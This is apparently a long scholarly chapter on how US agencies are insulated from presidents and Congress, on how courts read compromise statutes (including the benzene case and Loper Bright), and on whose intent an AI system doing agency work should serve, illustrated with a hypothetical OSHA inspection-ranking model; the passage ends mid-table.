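Funding an agency outside the appropriations process can now protect the president's influence over it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve at its director's request. The bureau's supporters wanted this arrangement so that a hostile Congress couldn't cut off its money. Since *Seila Law*, the president has been able to fire the director at will. The funding arrangement still limits Congress's influence, and a president who wants the bureau to do very little can choose a director who requests very little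 money.

#### The 2025 order on commissions

The White House review of major rules that Reagan began in 1981 had not covered the independent commissions. In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended the review to many of them. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy. It also barred executive branch employees from taking legal positions that contradict the president's or the attorney general's.

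This is the extra layer that Moe expected presidents to add, and it needed no statute. In the sixteen months between the order and *Slaughter*, a commissioner who refused to submit a rule could at least argue that disobeying the White House was not a lawful ground for dismissal. Commissioners no longer have that argument, so the order will probably be much more effective.

#### Staff and procedure

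The Court did not say whether its reasoning extends to career staff. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University administrative law expert, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language on subordinates was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service. Older precedents let Congress protect lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint, and *Slaughter* did not overrule them. Judge Furman's October ruling on career employees also went against the administration. But most employees who still have tenure enforce it through the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now dismiss. Even if employees' legal rights stay the same, the people who judge their appeals could become less willing to rule against him.

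Procedural insulation has survived best. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. It suggests that Congress could go further by requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto.

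The president could respond by dismissing both minority members. That would leave three members, too few for the four votes the commission needs to act. This would frustrate a president who wanted the commission to regulate but suit one who wanted it idle. In Moe's terms, such rules protect an agency's opponents better than its supporters. The same is generally true of the devices still in force, such as hearings, appeals and cost-benefit analysis, which opponents tend to ask for, while supporters have lost one of their main protections.

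The tenants' housing inspectorate shows how bad this can be for an agency's supporters. When friendly and hostile governments were equally likely, insulation raised its average value to the tenants from 50 a year to 65. If a court removes the protection but leaves the clumsy procedures, the inspectorate is worth 70 under friendly governments and nothing under hostile ones. That is an average of 35, so the tenants would have done better never to insulate it. When the agency is founded, insulation is therefore worthwhile only if the tenants think the protection has at least an even chance of holding.

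### Did the designers misjudge?

Moe's durability argument relies on veto points to protect agency structure, and in this case Congress did not repeal the FTC's removal protection. But six justices could end that protection even though Congress would not, so the argument is wrong as a general claim that whatever a coalition writes into law will stay in force.

The mistake mattered less for older agencies. If each term counts δ times as much as the one before, as in de Figueiredo's games, a device that was expected to be permanent but ends after n terms loses δⁿ of its value. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a term is four years. The FTC's protection lasted from 1914 to 2025, about 28 terms, so it lost only 5 percent of its value. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's lasted about 13 terms and lost a quarter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's director lost protection after about ten years,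 with 77 percent of the value still to come. The bureau's founders had written a single director into law in 2010, the same year the Court began striking down removal protections of this kind.

Removal protection may also have insulated agencies less than its designers expected. Lewis cites a study by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, which found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the NLRB through ordinary appointments. If the NLRB is typical, removal protection delayed a new president's control by about half a term. Sotomayor herself wrote that the FTC's priorities had shifted with each recent administration.

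One way to repair the theory is to count the courts among the groups that fight over structure. McNollgast did something similar when they argued that the New Dealers accepted judicial review because Roosevelt had appointed most of the judges. The six justices in the *Slaughter* majority are all Republican appointees, three of them Trump's. A coalition that holds the presidency and the Senate when seats fall vacant can therefore change an agency's structure without the votes to amend its statute. This takes decades and a good deal of luck, but it avoids most of the veto points that Moe relied on.

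However, judges are poor agents of the coalitions that appoint them. In 1935 liberal justices such as Louis Brandeis and Benjamin Cardozo ruled against a Democratic president. On the day the Court gave Trump control of the FTC, it kept him from removing a Federal Reserve governor. One would not expect either vote from justices who simply wanted their side to win. The theory can't predict rulings if it treats justices as partisans or as independent thinkers depending on which fits the ruling, because it could then explain any outcome afterwards.

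This history supports the theory's account of motives better than its account of durability. The House's quick amendment in 1935 is good evidence that legislators wanted protection from presidents and chose their devices with the courts in mind. The theory also suggests that if groups can no longer protect commissioners, they should ask for narrower powers, more detailed mandates, deadlines and rights to sue. Gorsuch's ratchet makes such changes unlikely for existing agencies, so they are more likely to appear in statutes that create new ones.

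## Reading intent from a compromise statute

Detailed mandates and rights to sue help a group only if the officials and judges who apply the statute read it as the group meant it. That is hard when two opposed sides wrote the text together. Suppose tenants won a clause in the housing law that orders the inspectorate to make every rented home safe, and landlords won another that allows only "reasonable" repair orders. An inspector finds a house where removing a small risk of fire would cost more than a year's rent. She wants to carry out the intent of the law, but she has to decide whether that means the tenants' intent or the landlords'.

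### Reconstructing the bargain

In *Legislative Intent*, McNollgast (1994) argue that a statute's intent is the agreement among those who passed it. They compare a statute to a contract. Two firms that sign a contract want different things, but their contract still has a meaning. A court filling a gap in it asks what the firms would have agreed to, and gives more weight to their chief negotiators than to their shareholders.

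A judge reading a statute should work out whose agreement the sponsors needed. These pivotal figures usually include committee chairs, party leaders, the moderates whose votes decided the outcome, and the president, unless Congress could have overridden his veto. Members who tried to gut the bill and lost don't count, even if they voted for it in the end.

The judge should then discount cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they are false. One congressman admitted in the Congressional Record that he was typing his speech in his office rather than delivering it. Individual members' speeches, minority reports and presidents' signing statements are all cheap talk. A floor manager, whom the majority appoints to steer a bill through debate, has more to lose, because colleagues who catch her misleading them will stop trusting her. Rejected amendments are also good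 evidence of what the coalition did not want.

McNollgast illustrate the method with a calculation. Suppose a judge thinks reading A has a 40 percent chance of being right, and readings B, C and D have 20 percent each. The floor manager endorsed D, and floor managers answer correctly nine times in ten. The chance that D is right rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69 percent, and A's chance falls to 15 percent.

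The method works less well if the House's floor manager endorsed C and the Senate's endorsed D. McNollgast then give each reading a chance of about 49 percent. But they also calculate an 81 percent chance that both managers told the truth and the coalition had disagreed without noticing, in which case it never agreed on either reading.

McNollgast apply the method to two court rulings, starting with the clean air ruling they had criticized in 1989. Judge John Pratt relied on the preface of the 1970 Act, which promised to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, although the Act's working sections told the EPA only to prevent harmful pollution. McNollgast think he rewrote the deal, because members from undeveloped regions had joined the coalition on the understanding that their regions could still grow. He also cited a Senate report but left out its passage accepting some deterioration where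 there was no alternative. They approve of the other ruling, from 1971, in which Judge Skelly Wright made the Atomic Energy Commission consider environmental harm at every stage of licensing a nuclear plant. Wright relied mostly on wording that two rival senators had negotiated and that the Senate had told its conference negotiators to keep.

### A legislature of many minds

Kenneth Shepsle called legislative intent an oxymoron in a 1992 article titled "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". Part of the difficulty is that majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose three legislators choose between a strict housing law, a mild one and none:

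| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Strict | Mild | None |
| Legislator 2 | Mild | None | Strict |
| Legislator 3 | None | Strict | Mild |

Suppose that among three legislators, two prefer a strict law to a mild one, two prefer a mild law to none, and two prefer none to a strict one. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred something else, and the result depends on the order of the votes. McNollgast reply that a statute can still have a meaning, just as a union's contract does even if most members would have voted for a different contract that nobody offered them. This reply holds as long as the legislators agreed on what they were passing.

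Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, doubt that a coalition always reaches a deal on the points that divide it. If one faction insists on approach A and another on approach B, the coalition can enact A, B, a compromise, both A and B despite knowing that they conflict, or nothing on the matter. Enacting both or neither is like preferring an even chance of $100 to a certain $50, because each faction gambles that a court or agency will later decide its way. Their example of A and B is the same conflict over clean air that McNollgast thought Judge Pratt had misread. If both factions knew about the contradiction, they had made no deal on that point that he could have misread.

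McNollgast allow for such gambles in a footnote, where they say that judges should then treat the law as a broad grant of authority and look only for its limits. This helps, but a judge first has to know that the gap is deliberate. Jorgensen and Shepsle doubt that the legislative record will always show this. A floor manager about to retire may think a useful lie is worth the damage to her reputation. Members also vote on a bill with many parts as a whole. If the landlords accepted a clause in exchange for something else, a judge who extends the clause makes them concede more than they agreed to.

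### The enacted words as the whole deal

Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo, in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, quote Judge Frank Easterbrook's view that legislatures have no "intents" or "designs" because they have many members. Textualists such as Easterbrook conclude that judges should apply the enacted words, because both houses and the president approved only those words. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, notes that legal realists, pragmatists and even many judges and scholars who interpret statutes according to their purpose also doubt legislative intent.

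The better argument for textualism, at least with a compromise statute, is that it protects what each side bargained for. If the landlords accepted the housing law only because it included the word "reasonable", a judge who relies on the law's general aim of safe housing gives the tenants something they had traded away. On this view, committee reports are a poor guide to the bargain because staff write them and few legislators read them. McNollgast reply that courts enforce contracts even when the people who signed them only skimmed what their lawyers wrote.

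McNollgast also object that strict textualists refuse to apply an unclear statute, which leaves things as they were. They call this the one result the coalition certainly did not intend, since nobody goes to the trouble of passing a law that changes nothing. Moe's theory gives a reason to doubt this, because some of the landlords' allies may have voted for the housing law hoping it would change very little.

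### The benzene case

The Occupational Safety and Health Act contains two provisions that are in tension. One defines a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The other requires the Secretary of Labor, when regulating toxic materials, to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee will suffer material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

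In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had strong evidence that benzene caused leukemia at high levels and very little evidence about levels below 10. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve and afford.

OSHA estimated that its new benzene limit would require employers to invest about $266 million and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. It put the cost in one part of the oil industry at $82,000 for each of 300 workers. An industry witness estimated that the limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected his estimate and said that nobody could calculate the number.

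In 1980 five justices voted to strike down the benzene limit but could not agree on a reason. Scalia, in *A Note on the Benzene Case*, called the ruling a "three-one-one-four split decision" that settled little beyond the rule itself.

Justice Stevens, writing for the plurality, read the two provisions together to mean that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk, so OSHA has to show such a risk before it can regulate. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from gasoline fumes significant. He saw the statute as a bargain meant to restrain OSHA, since Congress had refused to let the Secretary close dangerous plants on his own and the Senate had narrowed protection from "any" harm to "material" harm. Stevens left open whether a standard's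 benefits must justify its costs, but Justice Powell, who agreed with most of the opinion, thought they must.

Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the provision on toxic materials set out the bargain. Congress knew that the science was uncertain and told the Secretary to act on the "best available evidence" anyway. Opponents had won two limits, the words "material" and "feasible", and OSHA had respected both. He thought "reasonably necessary or appropriate" was a stock phrase in regulatory laws, and that the plurality had treated it as a concession nobody had negotiated.

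Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, argued that legislators had struck no bargain on this point. According to his opinion, an early House draft ordered the Secretary to protect workers from any harm and did not mention feasibility. Senator Javits worried that this might require absolute safety, so a Senate committee added the word "feasibly". Senator Dominick still thought the sentence demanded a "utopia" and moved to delete it, but then settled for the final wording, "to the extent feasible".

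The Secretary took the phrase to mean whatever technology and an industry's finances would allow, and industry took it to mean whatever was worth the cost. Rehnquist called feasibility "a legislative mirage, appearing to some Members but not to others". He thought Congress had faced a clear choice between weighing lives against money and protecting lives until an industry was close to ruin, had found it too divisive, and had left it to the Secretary. He would have struck down the sentence wherever OSHA could not identify or achieve a safe level, because he believed the Constitution requires Congress to make such choices itself.

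Rehnquist's account of how Congress behaved is close to Jorgensen and Shepsle's, but he would have canceled the gamble, while they would let the courts decide it. McNollgast's method gets a little further than Rehnquist did. A sponsor of the bill accepted Dominick's amendment and agreed with his explanation of it, so the two sides had settled that workplaces need not be free of all risk, but not whether OSHA could ignore costs that an industry could bear. It is also unclear how McNollgast would classify Dominick, who first tried to delete the sentence and then helped to write it. *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* proposes that later decisions about a text should outweigh earlier ones, which would make his complaints about the earlier draft weak evidence of the final text's meaning.

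In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held five to three that Congress had already balanced costs against benefits by putting workers' health ahead of everything except feasibility. That is close to Marshall's reading, although Stevens's requirement of significant risk still applied. In 1987 OSHA again set the benzene limit at 1 part per million, this time with a finding of significant risk.

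### Who fills the gaps now

In *Chevron* (1984), the Court made agencies responsible for filling most gaps in statutes. Reagan's EPA had changed its reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act so that a whole plant could count as one source. A company could then add pollution at one chimney if it cut pollution at another. Stevens, again writing the opinion, suggested that Congress might have wanted the EPA to decide, might not have thought about the question, or might have been split, with neither side able to win and both deciding "to take their chances with the scheme devised by the agency". He said it did not matter which had happened, because judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency if a statute was unclear.

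*Chevron* let the agency decide the outcome of Jorgensen and Shepsle's lottery, and since the agency could change its interpretation, each new president could seek a different outcome. Stevens defended this by arguing that presidents, unlike judges, answer to voters.

*Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and that even an unclear statute has a single best meaning. This fits badly with a statute that includes competing goals because legislators could not agree on one. Judges must then make the choice that Congress avoided. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that such choices often involve policy and that Congress would rather leave them to the agency.

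Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give agencies discretion, and Roberts mentioned words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" as signs that it has. The OSH Act uses similar words, so OSHA can probably still choose how strict a limit to set within the bounds of the 1980 and 1981 rulings. Opponents have also tried to revive Rehnquist's argument in a challenge to OSHA's power to set safety standards. The Court declined to hear the case in 2024, although Justice Thomas wanted to take it.

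On other questions, *Loper Bright* makes coalitional drift harder. Once the courts have settled the best meaning of a phrase, a new president cannot change it by having the agency reinterpret the law. This benefits whichever side the judges agree with, even if the other side gave up more to get the phrase.

Presidents have meanwhile gained control over the readings agencies put forward. Under the 2025 order on independent commissions, a commission's lawyers can't defend a reading the president rejects, and since the *Slaughter* ruling he can probably dismiss commissioners who try. In April 2025 Trump also told agencies to repeal rules that conflicted with a list of recent rulings, including *Loper Bright*, and to skip the usual public comment where the law allowed.

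Courts can still overrule the president's interpretation, but only if someone brings a case. A strict rule is fairly easy to get into court, because the businesses it regulates will sue. It is much harder to challenge an agency that decides a statute requires little of it and writes no rule, since judges rarely order an agency to act unless the law sets a deadline. The president's interpretation is therefore most likely to stand when he wants an agency to do less.

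### What a career official owes

Finding the bargain does not settle whether an official should follow it when the president wants something else. Rodriguez argues more generally that a theory of what people do cannot replace a theory of what they ought to do.

Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer argued in 1940 and 1941 over how officials should be held accountable. Friedrich thought politicians could not supervise modern administration in detail, so officials also had to answer to the standards of their profession and to public feeling. Finer replied that officials who decide for themselves what the public needs endanger democracy, and that elected politicians should direct them as closely as possible. Finer's answer is simple when the politicians agree, but it doesn't tell an official what to do when a statute conflicts with the president's wishes, since both come from elected politicians.

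John Rohr, who wrote on the ethics of public administration, based his argument on the oath American officials take to support the Constitution, which does not mention the president. In *Ethics for Bureaucrats* (1978) he argued that unelected officials should use their discretion according to "regime values", the basic commitments of their political system, which they could learn by studying Supreme Court opinions, including dissents. In *To Run a Constitution* (1986) he went further, arguing that career officials were subordinate to Congress, the president and the courts together, and could sometimes choose which to favor in order to keep the three in balance.

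This gives officials a reason to take the statute seriously when a president would like to ignore it. It also gives them a good deal of power. An OSHA official who dislikes the president's policy could favor Congress this year and the White House after the next election, and justify both choices as balance. Rohr expected officials to use this power with restraint, but the administration complains that some of them lack that restraint and resist its policies.

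Dennis Thompson argued in "The Possibility of Administrative Ethics" (1985) that officials have options besides obeying or resigning. An official can object inside the agency while still doing the work, take the objection outside while still doing the work, openly refuse to help, or secretly obstruct the policy. Each option needs a stronger justification than the one before, and secret obstruction needs the strongest because nobody can hold the official to account for it.

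Which step is justified depends largely on how much the statute settles. Suppose the president wants a weaker limit on a chemical than OSHA's scientists recommend. If the law leaves the level to the Secretary's judgment, the scientists should give honest advice and a full record, then cooperate. If the law sets a deadline and the president tells them to ignore it, he is asking them to break the law. If he tells them to report that a limit is infeasible when their evidence shows the industry could meet it, he is asking them to falsify the record that judges and Congress rely on. They can refuse either order without taking sides on how strict the limit should be.

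Federal law protects most employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. This protection helps little when the statute is a compromise that people can honestly read in two ways, because an employee who refuses and turns out to be wrong about the law may lose the protection. The 8,000 officials whom Trump moved into the new category in June 2026 no longer have this protection by statute.

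## Whose intent an AI administrator should serve

A career official who thinks an order conflicts with a statute has to work out what she owes Congress and what she owes the president. When an AI system does part of her job, the people who train the model, choose it and write its instructions settle that question in advance. Political opponents who fight over an agency's staff and procedures can now fight over those choices too.

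### What agencies do with AI, and under what rules

American agencies already use AI for a good deal of sorting and screening. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, reports that FBI algorithms assess thousands of tip-line calls a day, and that the federal cybersecurity agency's systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. He also describes a more political use by the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team. In early 2025, it used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge from employees' weekly reports whether their work was essential.

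These uses still fall well short of an AI administrator. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) judge that AI has not yet transformed how the executive branch works, but expect it to. In a White House (2025) announcement, the federal technology official Greg Barbaccia blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules.

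Congress requires most agencies to list their uses of AI every year, but the detailed rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers independent commissions as well as departments. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, keep people in a position to intervene, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system if compliance would raise the overall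 risk or seriously impede critical operations.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a White House executive order of July 2025, addresses political bias by requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order's main target is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it calls a destructive ideology.

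OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms that December. Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, model documentation, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

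The neutrality order restrains developers much more than it restrains the government. An agency can add its own instructions to a model, and OMB lists customizable system instructions among the features that agencies may ask vendors about. If political appointees tell a model to treat an industry leniently, the judgment comes from the agency rather than the developer, and the order's neutrality rule does not clearly forbid it. The truthfulness rule might be a stronger restraint if the appointees wanted false figures, but it too sets conditions for which models agencies buy.

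These rules are also easy to replace. The April memorandum rescinded a Biden-era one less than three months after Trump took office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that revoking President Biden's order on AI did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. As its title suggests, much of the substance survived, but it did so because the new officials kept it. The December guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Neither the July order nor the April memorandum gives members of the public rights they can enforce in court.

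### Three workplaces and three orders

A hypothetical system that ranks workplaces for OSHA inspections could rank them differently depending on whom it serves. For each workplace, it estimates how many serious injuries an inspection would prevent and how much the employer would have to spend on repairs. It multiplies the number of injuries by a dollar value, subtracts the employer's cost, and ranks workplaces by the result. The outgoing president's appointees set the value of preventing an injury at $3 million, but the new president's appointees want $1 million.

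| Workplace | Injuries prevented | Employer's cost | Written complaint from workers | Score at $3 million | Score at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 0.30 | $200,000 | No | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| Warehouse | 0.20 | $20,000 | No | $580,000 | $180,000 |
| Nursing home | 0.05 | $10,000 | Yes | $140,000 | $40,000 |

The foundry is first on the inspection list when the figure is $3 million, but the warehouse is first when it is $1 million. They switch places at $1.8 million. Changing the figure can therefore reorder inspections without anyone amending a statute or dismissing an inspector, and the staff who drive to the warehouse may never learn that the list was different a month earlier.

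Suppose the appointees give two other orders. One is to stop giving priority to workers' written complaints. The other is to move a company to the top of the list because its owner campaigned against the president.

OMB's rules might not cover the system. Workplace inspections are not on the list of uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, so coverage would depend on the general definition, which includes effects on health and safety. OSHA could argue that the ranking isn't a "principal basis" for what its managers do because they only consult it. A fixed formula that officials wrote themselves would not be AI under the memorandum, even if it produced the same list.

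### The president or the agency head

The simplest answer is that the system should do what the current government wants. Voters chose the president, and the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission rested on his responsibility for his subordinates. The dollar value placed on an injury is a good example of a choice for an elected politician. Economists can estimate it, but how much to burden employers for safety is a political question. A career analyst who kept the figure at $3 million would be overriding an election.

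Rozenshtein takes this reasoning to its logical conclusion. Presidents have never controlled the bureaucracy in practice, because one person cannot supervise millions of employees, and those employees can delay, misread the president's wishes or not know them. An AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could fill that gap as his "cognitive proxy". Agencies could run every memo past it, and it could supply a presidential opinion on matters he had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. The president could occasionally check a sample of its decisions.

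Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, describes this to warn against it. He thinks the slack, professional independence and expert dissent that frustrate presidents may also prevent tyranny. In a reply, DiNapoli (2026) considers how a model centered on the Oval Office could change decision-making, records and the constitutional limits on the president. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter are less categorical, and treat how much friction liberty needs as an open question.

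Another objection accepts that elected presidents should be in charge, but holds that a prediction of what the president would want is not a decision by the president. If the model infers from his speeches that he would value an injury at $1 million, nobody has chosen that figure, and he can truthfully deny having chosen it. Checking a sample of the model's decisions doesn't solve this. If the model misjudges him in 5 percent of 10,000 decisions, a sample of 100 would turn up about five of the 500 mistakes, which is enough to estimate how often the model is wrong but leaves nearly all the mistakes in place.

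The president and the agency head are also different principals. The OSH Act gives its powers to the Secretary of Labor. A president who disagrees with the Secretary can dismiss him, but the dismissal is public and the Senate has a say over the permanent replacement. If the White House writes the AI system's instructions, the Secretary keeps his title while someone else makes his decisions. The case for presidential control rests on voters being able to see who is responsible, so it supports instructions given openly by a named official much better than it supports control through a proxy.

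It does not support the order about the owner who campaigned against the president, and few defenders of presidential power would say it does.

### The coalition that passed the statute

McNollgast's account of statutes implies that a faithful system would serve the bargain of 1970. That bargain makes the right response to some orders clear. Congress rejected President Nixon's exemption for small employers, so the system should refuse an instruction to leave all small firms off the list. Workers' right to request an inspection was part of the deal, so their complaints should keep their priority. But the bargain doesn't establish the dollar value of an injury, since the negotiators left even the meaning of "feasible" unsettled.

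AI also changes the bargain in a way that no instruction can fully correct. Opponents of a law often settle for limits on what the agency can afford to do. In the earlier housing example, tenants and landlords agreed on a law that promised to inspect every building, with money for only 40 percent. If an AI system does the scheduling, paperwork and record searches so cheaply that inspectors can reach 80 percent on the same budget, the agency follows the text of the law more closely but departs from the deal. The landlords lose a limit they bargained for, without any legislator having voted to remove it.

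Rozenshtein makes a similar point about penalties, using workplace safety as one example. Congress set harsh penalties on the understanding that officials would ignore most minor violations. If a system detected all of these violations and officials acted on each one, they would punish people more severely than Congress intended.

AI could also weaken the opponents' procedures by speeding up analysis, which would shorten the delays those procedures cause. But employers can use AI to write longer comments and contest more citations, so it is hard to say which side would gain.

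The strongest objection to this answer is that a system that took the coalition's intent seriously would therefore sometimes have to do less than it could. The bargain over capacity was never written down, so nobody could tell the system how much less to do. And an agency would struggle to justify leaving a known hazard at the foundry on the grounds that some senators in 1970 had expected the agency to have few inspectors.

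### The law as written

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They should refuse illegal orders, above all in government, and the law should impose duties directly on them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation, identifies the proposal's central innovation as giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

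Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this assumption is out of date, because current models can read statutes and court rulings and could ask a lawyer about hard cases. They focus on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, where most people agree on what counts as a violation.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever it helps their principals and the principals will not suffer for it. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the statute that allows such suits covers only persons and the state itself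 may be immune. The example works less well for federal agencies because, as they acknowledge, federal officers are already largely protected from such suits. The public would therefore lose less if AI replaced them.

For OSHA, a law-following system would refuse two of the three orders. Shelving workers' complaints would breach the Act's duty to inspect when a complaint is well founded. Inspecting the critic's company first would punish him for political speech. It would also make it harder for OSHA to enter the workplace. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer can insist on a warrant, which OSHA can get by showing that it chose the workplace under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

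Once the nursing home is back on the list, an office with time for two inspections has one left, and the dollar value determines whether it goes to the foundry or the warehouse. A lawyer could object that the employer's repair costs shouldn't count at all, because existing standards already require the repairs. But the Act doesn't specify how OSHA should choose among workplaces where nobody has complained, and another lawyer could answer that an agency with too few inspectors may consider whatever it likes. Both are honest readings of the Act. The law-following system still serves its principal, so where the statute doesn't settle the choice, it does what the new appointees say.

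The law is least settled on choices like this one. Rozenshtein notes that courts presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, because agencies have to ration their resources. The owner of an inspected warehouse can go to court, but workers at the foundry that dropped down the list usually can't, so judges seldom rule on whether the ranking was lawful.

The strongest objection to this answer is that it doesn't settle whose reading of the law the system should apply. If the people who instruct the system must stick to the president's legal positions, as the 2025 order on independent commissions requires, the system will follow the administration's view of the law wherever no court has ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this danger in their 2026 agenda, where they ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, needs reform to stop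 biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. If the system instead applies its own reading, whoever trained it gains some of a judge's power. Rozenshtein lists law-following AI among the possible remedies, but adds that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

Lawyers have started to work on this question. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports on three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and does not claim that they reached a consensus.

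Even so, following the law helps in the OSHA case because it rules out the two orders that are hardest to defend, whichever party gives them, without requiring anyone to agree on how much to spend to prevent an injury.

### The agency's own procedure

A system could also judge a decision only by how it was made, regardless of who is right. It would accept a new value for an injury if the official with authority over inspections had adopted it on the record, with reasons, after whatever consultation the agency's rules require. It would reject the same number if it came in a phone call from the White House or an unexplained edit to the system prompt. This resembles John Rohr's view that officials answer to Congress, the president and the courts together, except that the system would not be free to choose among them.

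The April memorandum contains a weak version of this. An agency must reassess a high-impact system after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Cutting the value of an injury by two thirds, so that inspectors go to different workplaces, would plausibly qualify. The agency would then need a new assessment, signed by the person who accepts the risk. OMB also lists cases in which a system "silently declines to take an action" among the ways AI can cause harm, and this is what happens to the foundry.

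The appeals that the memorandum requires would help employers more than workers. An employer knows when an inspector has come, but workers at the foundry don't know that they were next on the list before the value changed, so they wouldn't know to appeal. OSHA's review commission already has this bias, because it hears only about inspections that took place.

The main objection, from Moe's theory, is that political opponents use procedure to fight over agencies, so a system that defers to procedure serves whoever shaped it to their advantage. Opponents of inspections could ask for a public comment period and a small business panel before every change to the ranking. A government that favored inspections and wanted to respond to a new hazard would then have to keep using last year's list. The process in the memorandum has the opposite weakness, because the people who run it report to the agency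 head and OMB can rescind the memorandum as quickly as it rescinded the previous one.

Still, this answer handles the dollar value better than law-following does. It lets the new government choose but makes it take responsibility for the choice, and the foundry's workers, their union or a committee of Congress can find out what changed and who signed.

### The developer's rules

The companies that make AI models also set rules for them. OpenAI publishes its rules as a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. Both documents describe how a model should behave, say whose instructions take priority, and set limits that customers cannot remove. A company's acceptable use policy separately restricts what customers may do with the product. O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

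The best argument for this answer is that a developer's rules apply to every customer. They do not change when a new president takes office, and the company has a commercial reason to avoid appearing to serve one party. In Moe's terms, the developer would be an extra veto point that no president appoints.

No voter appoints the AI supplier either. A company that refused to let OSHA rank workplaces in a certain way would be overruling the government on a question of public policy, and it might do so for commercial reasons. Some suppliers are also employers that OSHA inspects. Amazon, for example, sells AI models and runs warehouses, so it would have an interest in how a ranking scored warehouses. The contract terms that OMB requires would reveal some of this, but they focus on ideological bias and rely heavily on what suppliers disclose.

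Governments can also get around a developer's refusal. The Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 on employees' emails, and Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download and run Llama.

A developer has more influence over the gaps in instructions than over the instructions themselves. Legislators who can't agree on a number can write "feasible" into a statute and leave the argument for later, but the formula in the OSHA example won't run without a number. An agency that wants to avoid choosing one can use a language model and tell it to weigh costs "reasonably". The model will still rank the foundry above or below the warehouse, because of something in its training. The developer has then settled a political question, probably without noticing, and the agency's appointees can say that they never gave an order. The neutrality order would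 not cover this unless the developer had done it on purpose.

### What happens to insulation

When an AI system replaces staff, some of the devices in Moe's theory lose their effect. A model trained on engineering manuals may judge boilers as competently as the engineers that winning groups hire in his theory, but it has no license or reputation to lose, and new instructions change its behavior at once.

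Tenure doesn't protect a system prompt. The present administration took about seventeen months from reviving its order on career staff to naming the first 8,000 posts, and it still faces lawsuits. If an AI system did the work of 8,000 people, officials could rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. OMB's reassessment rules and any statute that fixes the criteria would still provide some protection, but a new government would no longer face the delay that tenure imposes.

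The earlier two-period example of drift shows how this changes the bargaining. The coalition wants 3, its rival wants 8, and tenured staff settle at 5. Losses are again squared distances, and p is the chance that the rival takes over in the second period.

| Design | Coalition's loss | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured staff who settle at 5 | 8 | 18 |
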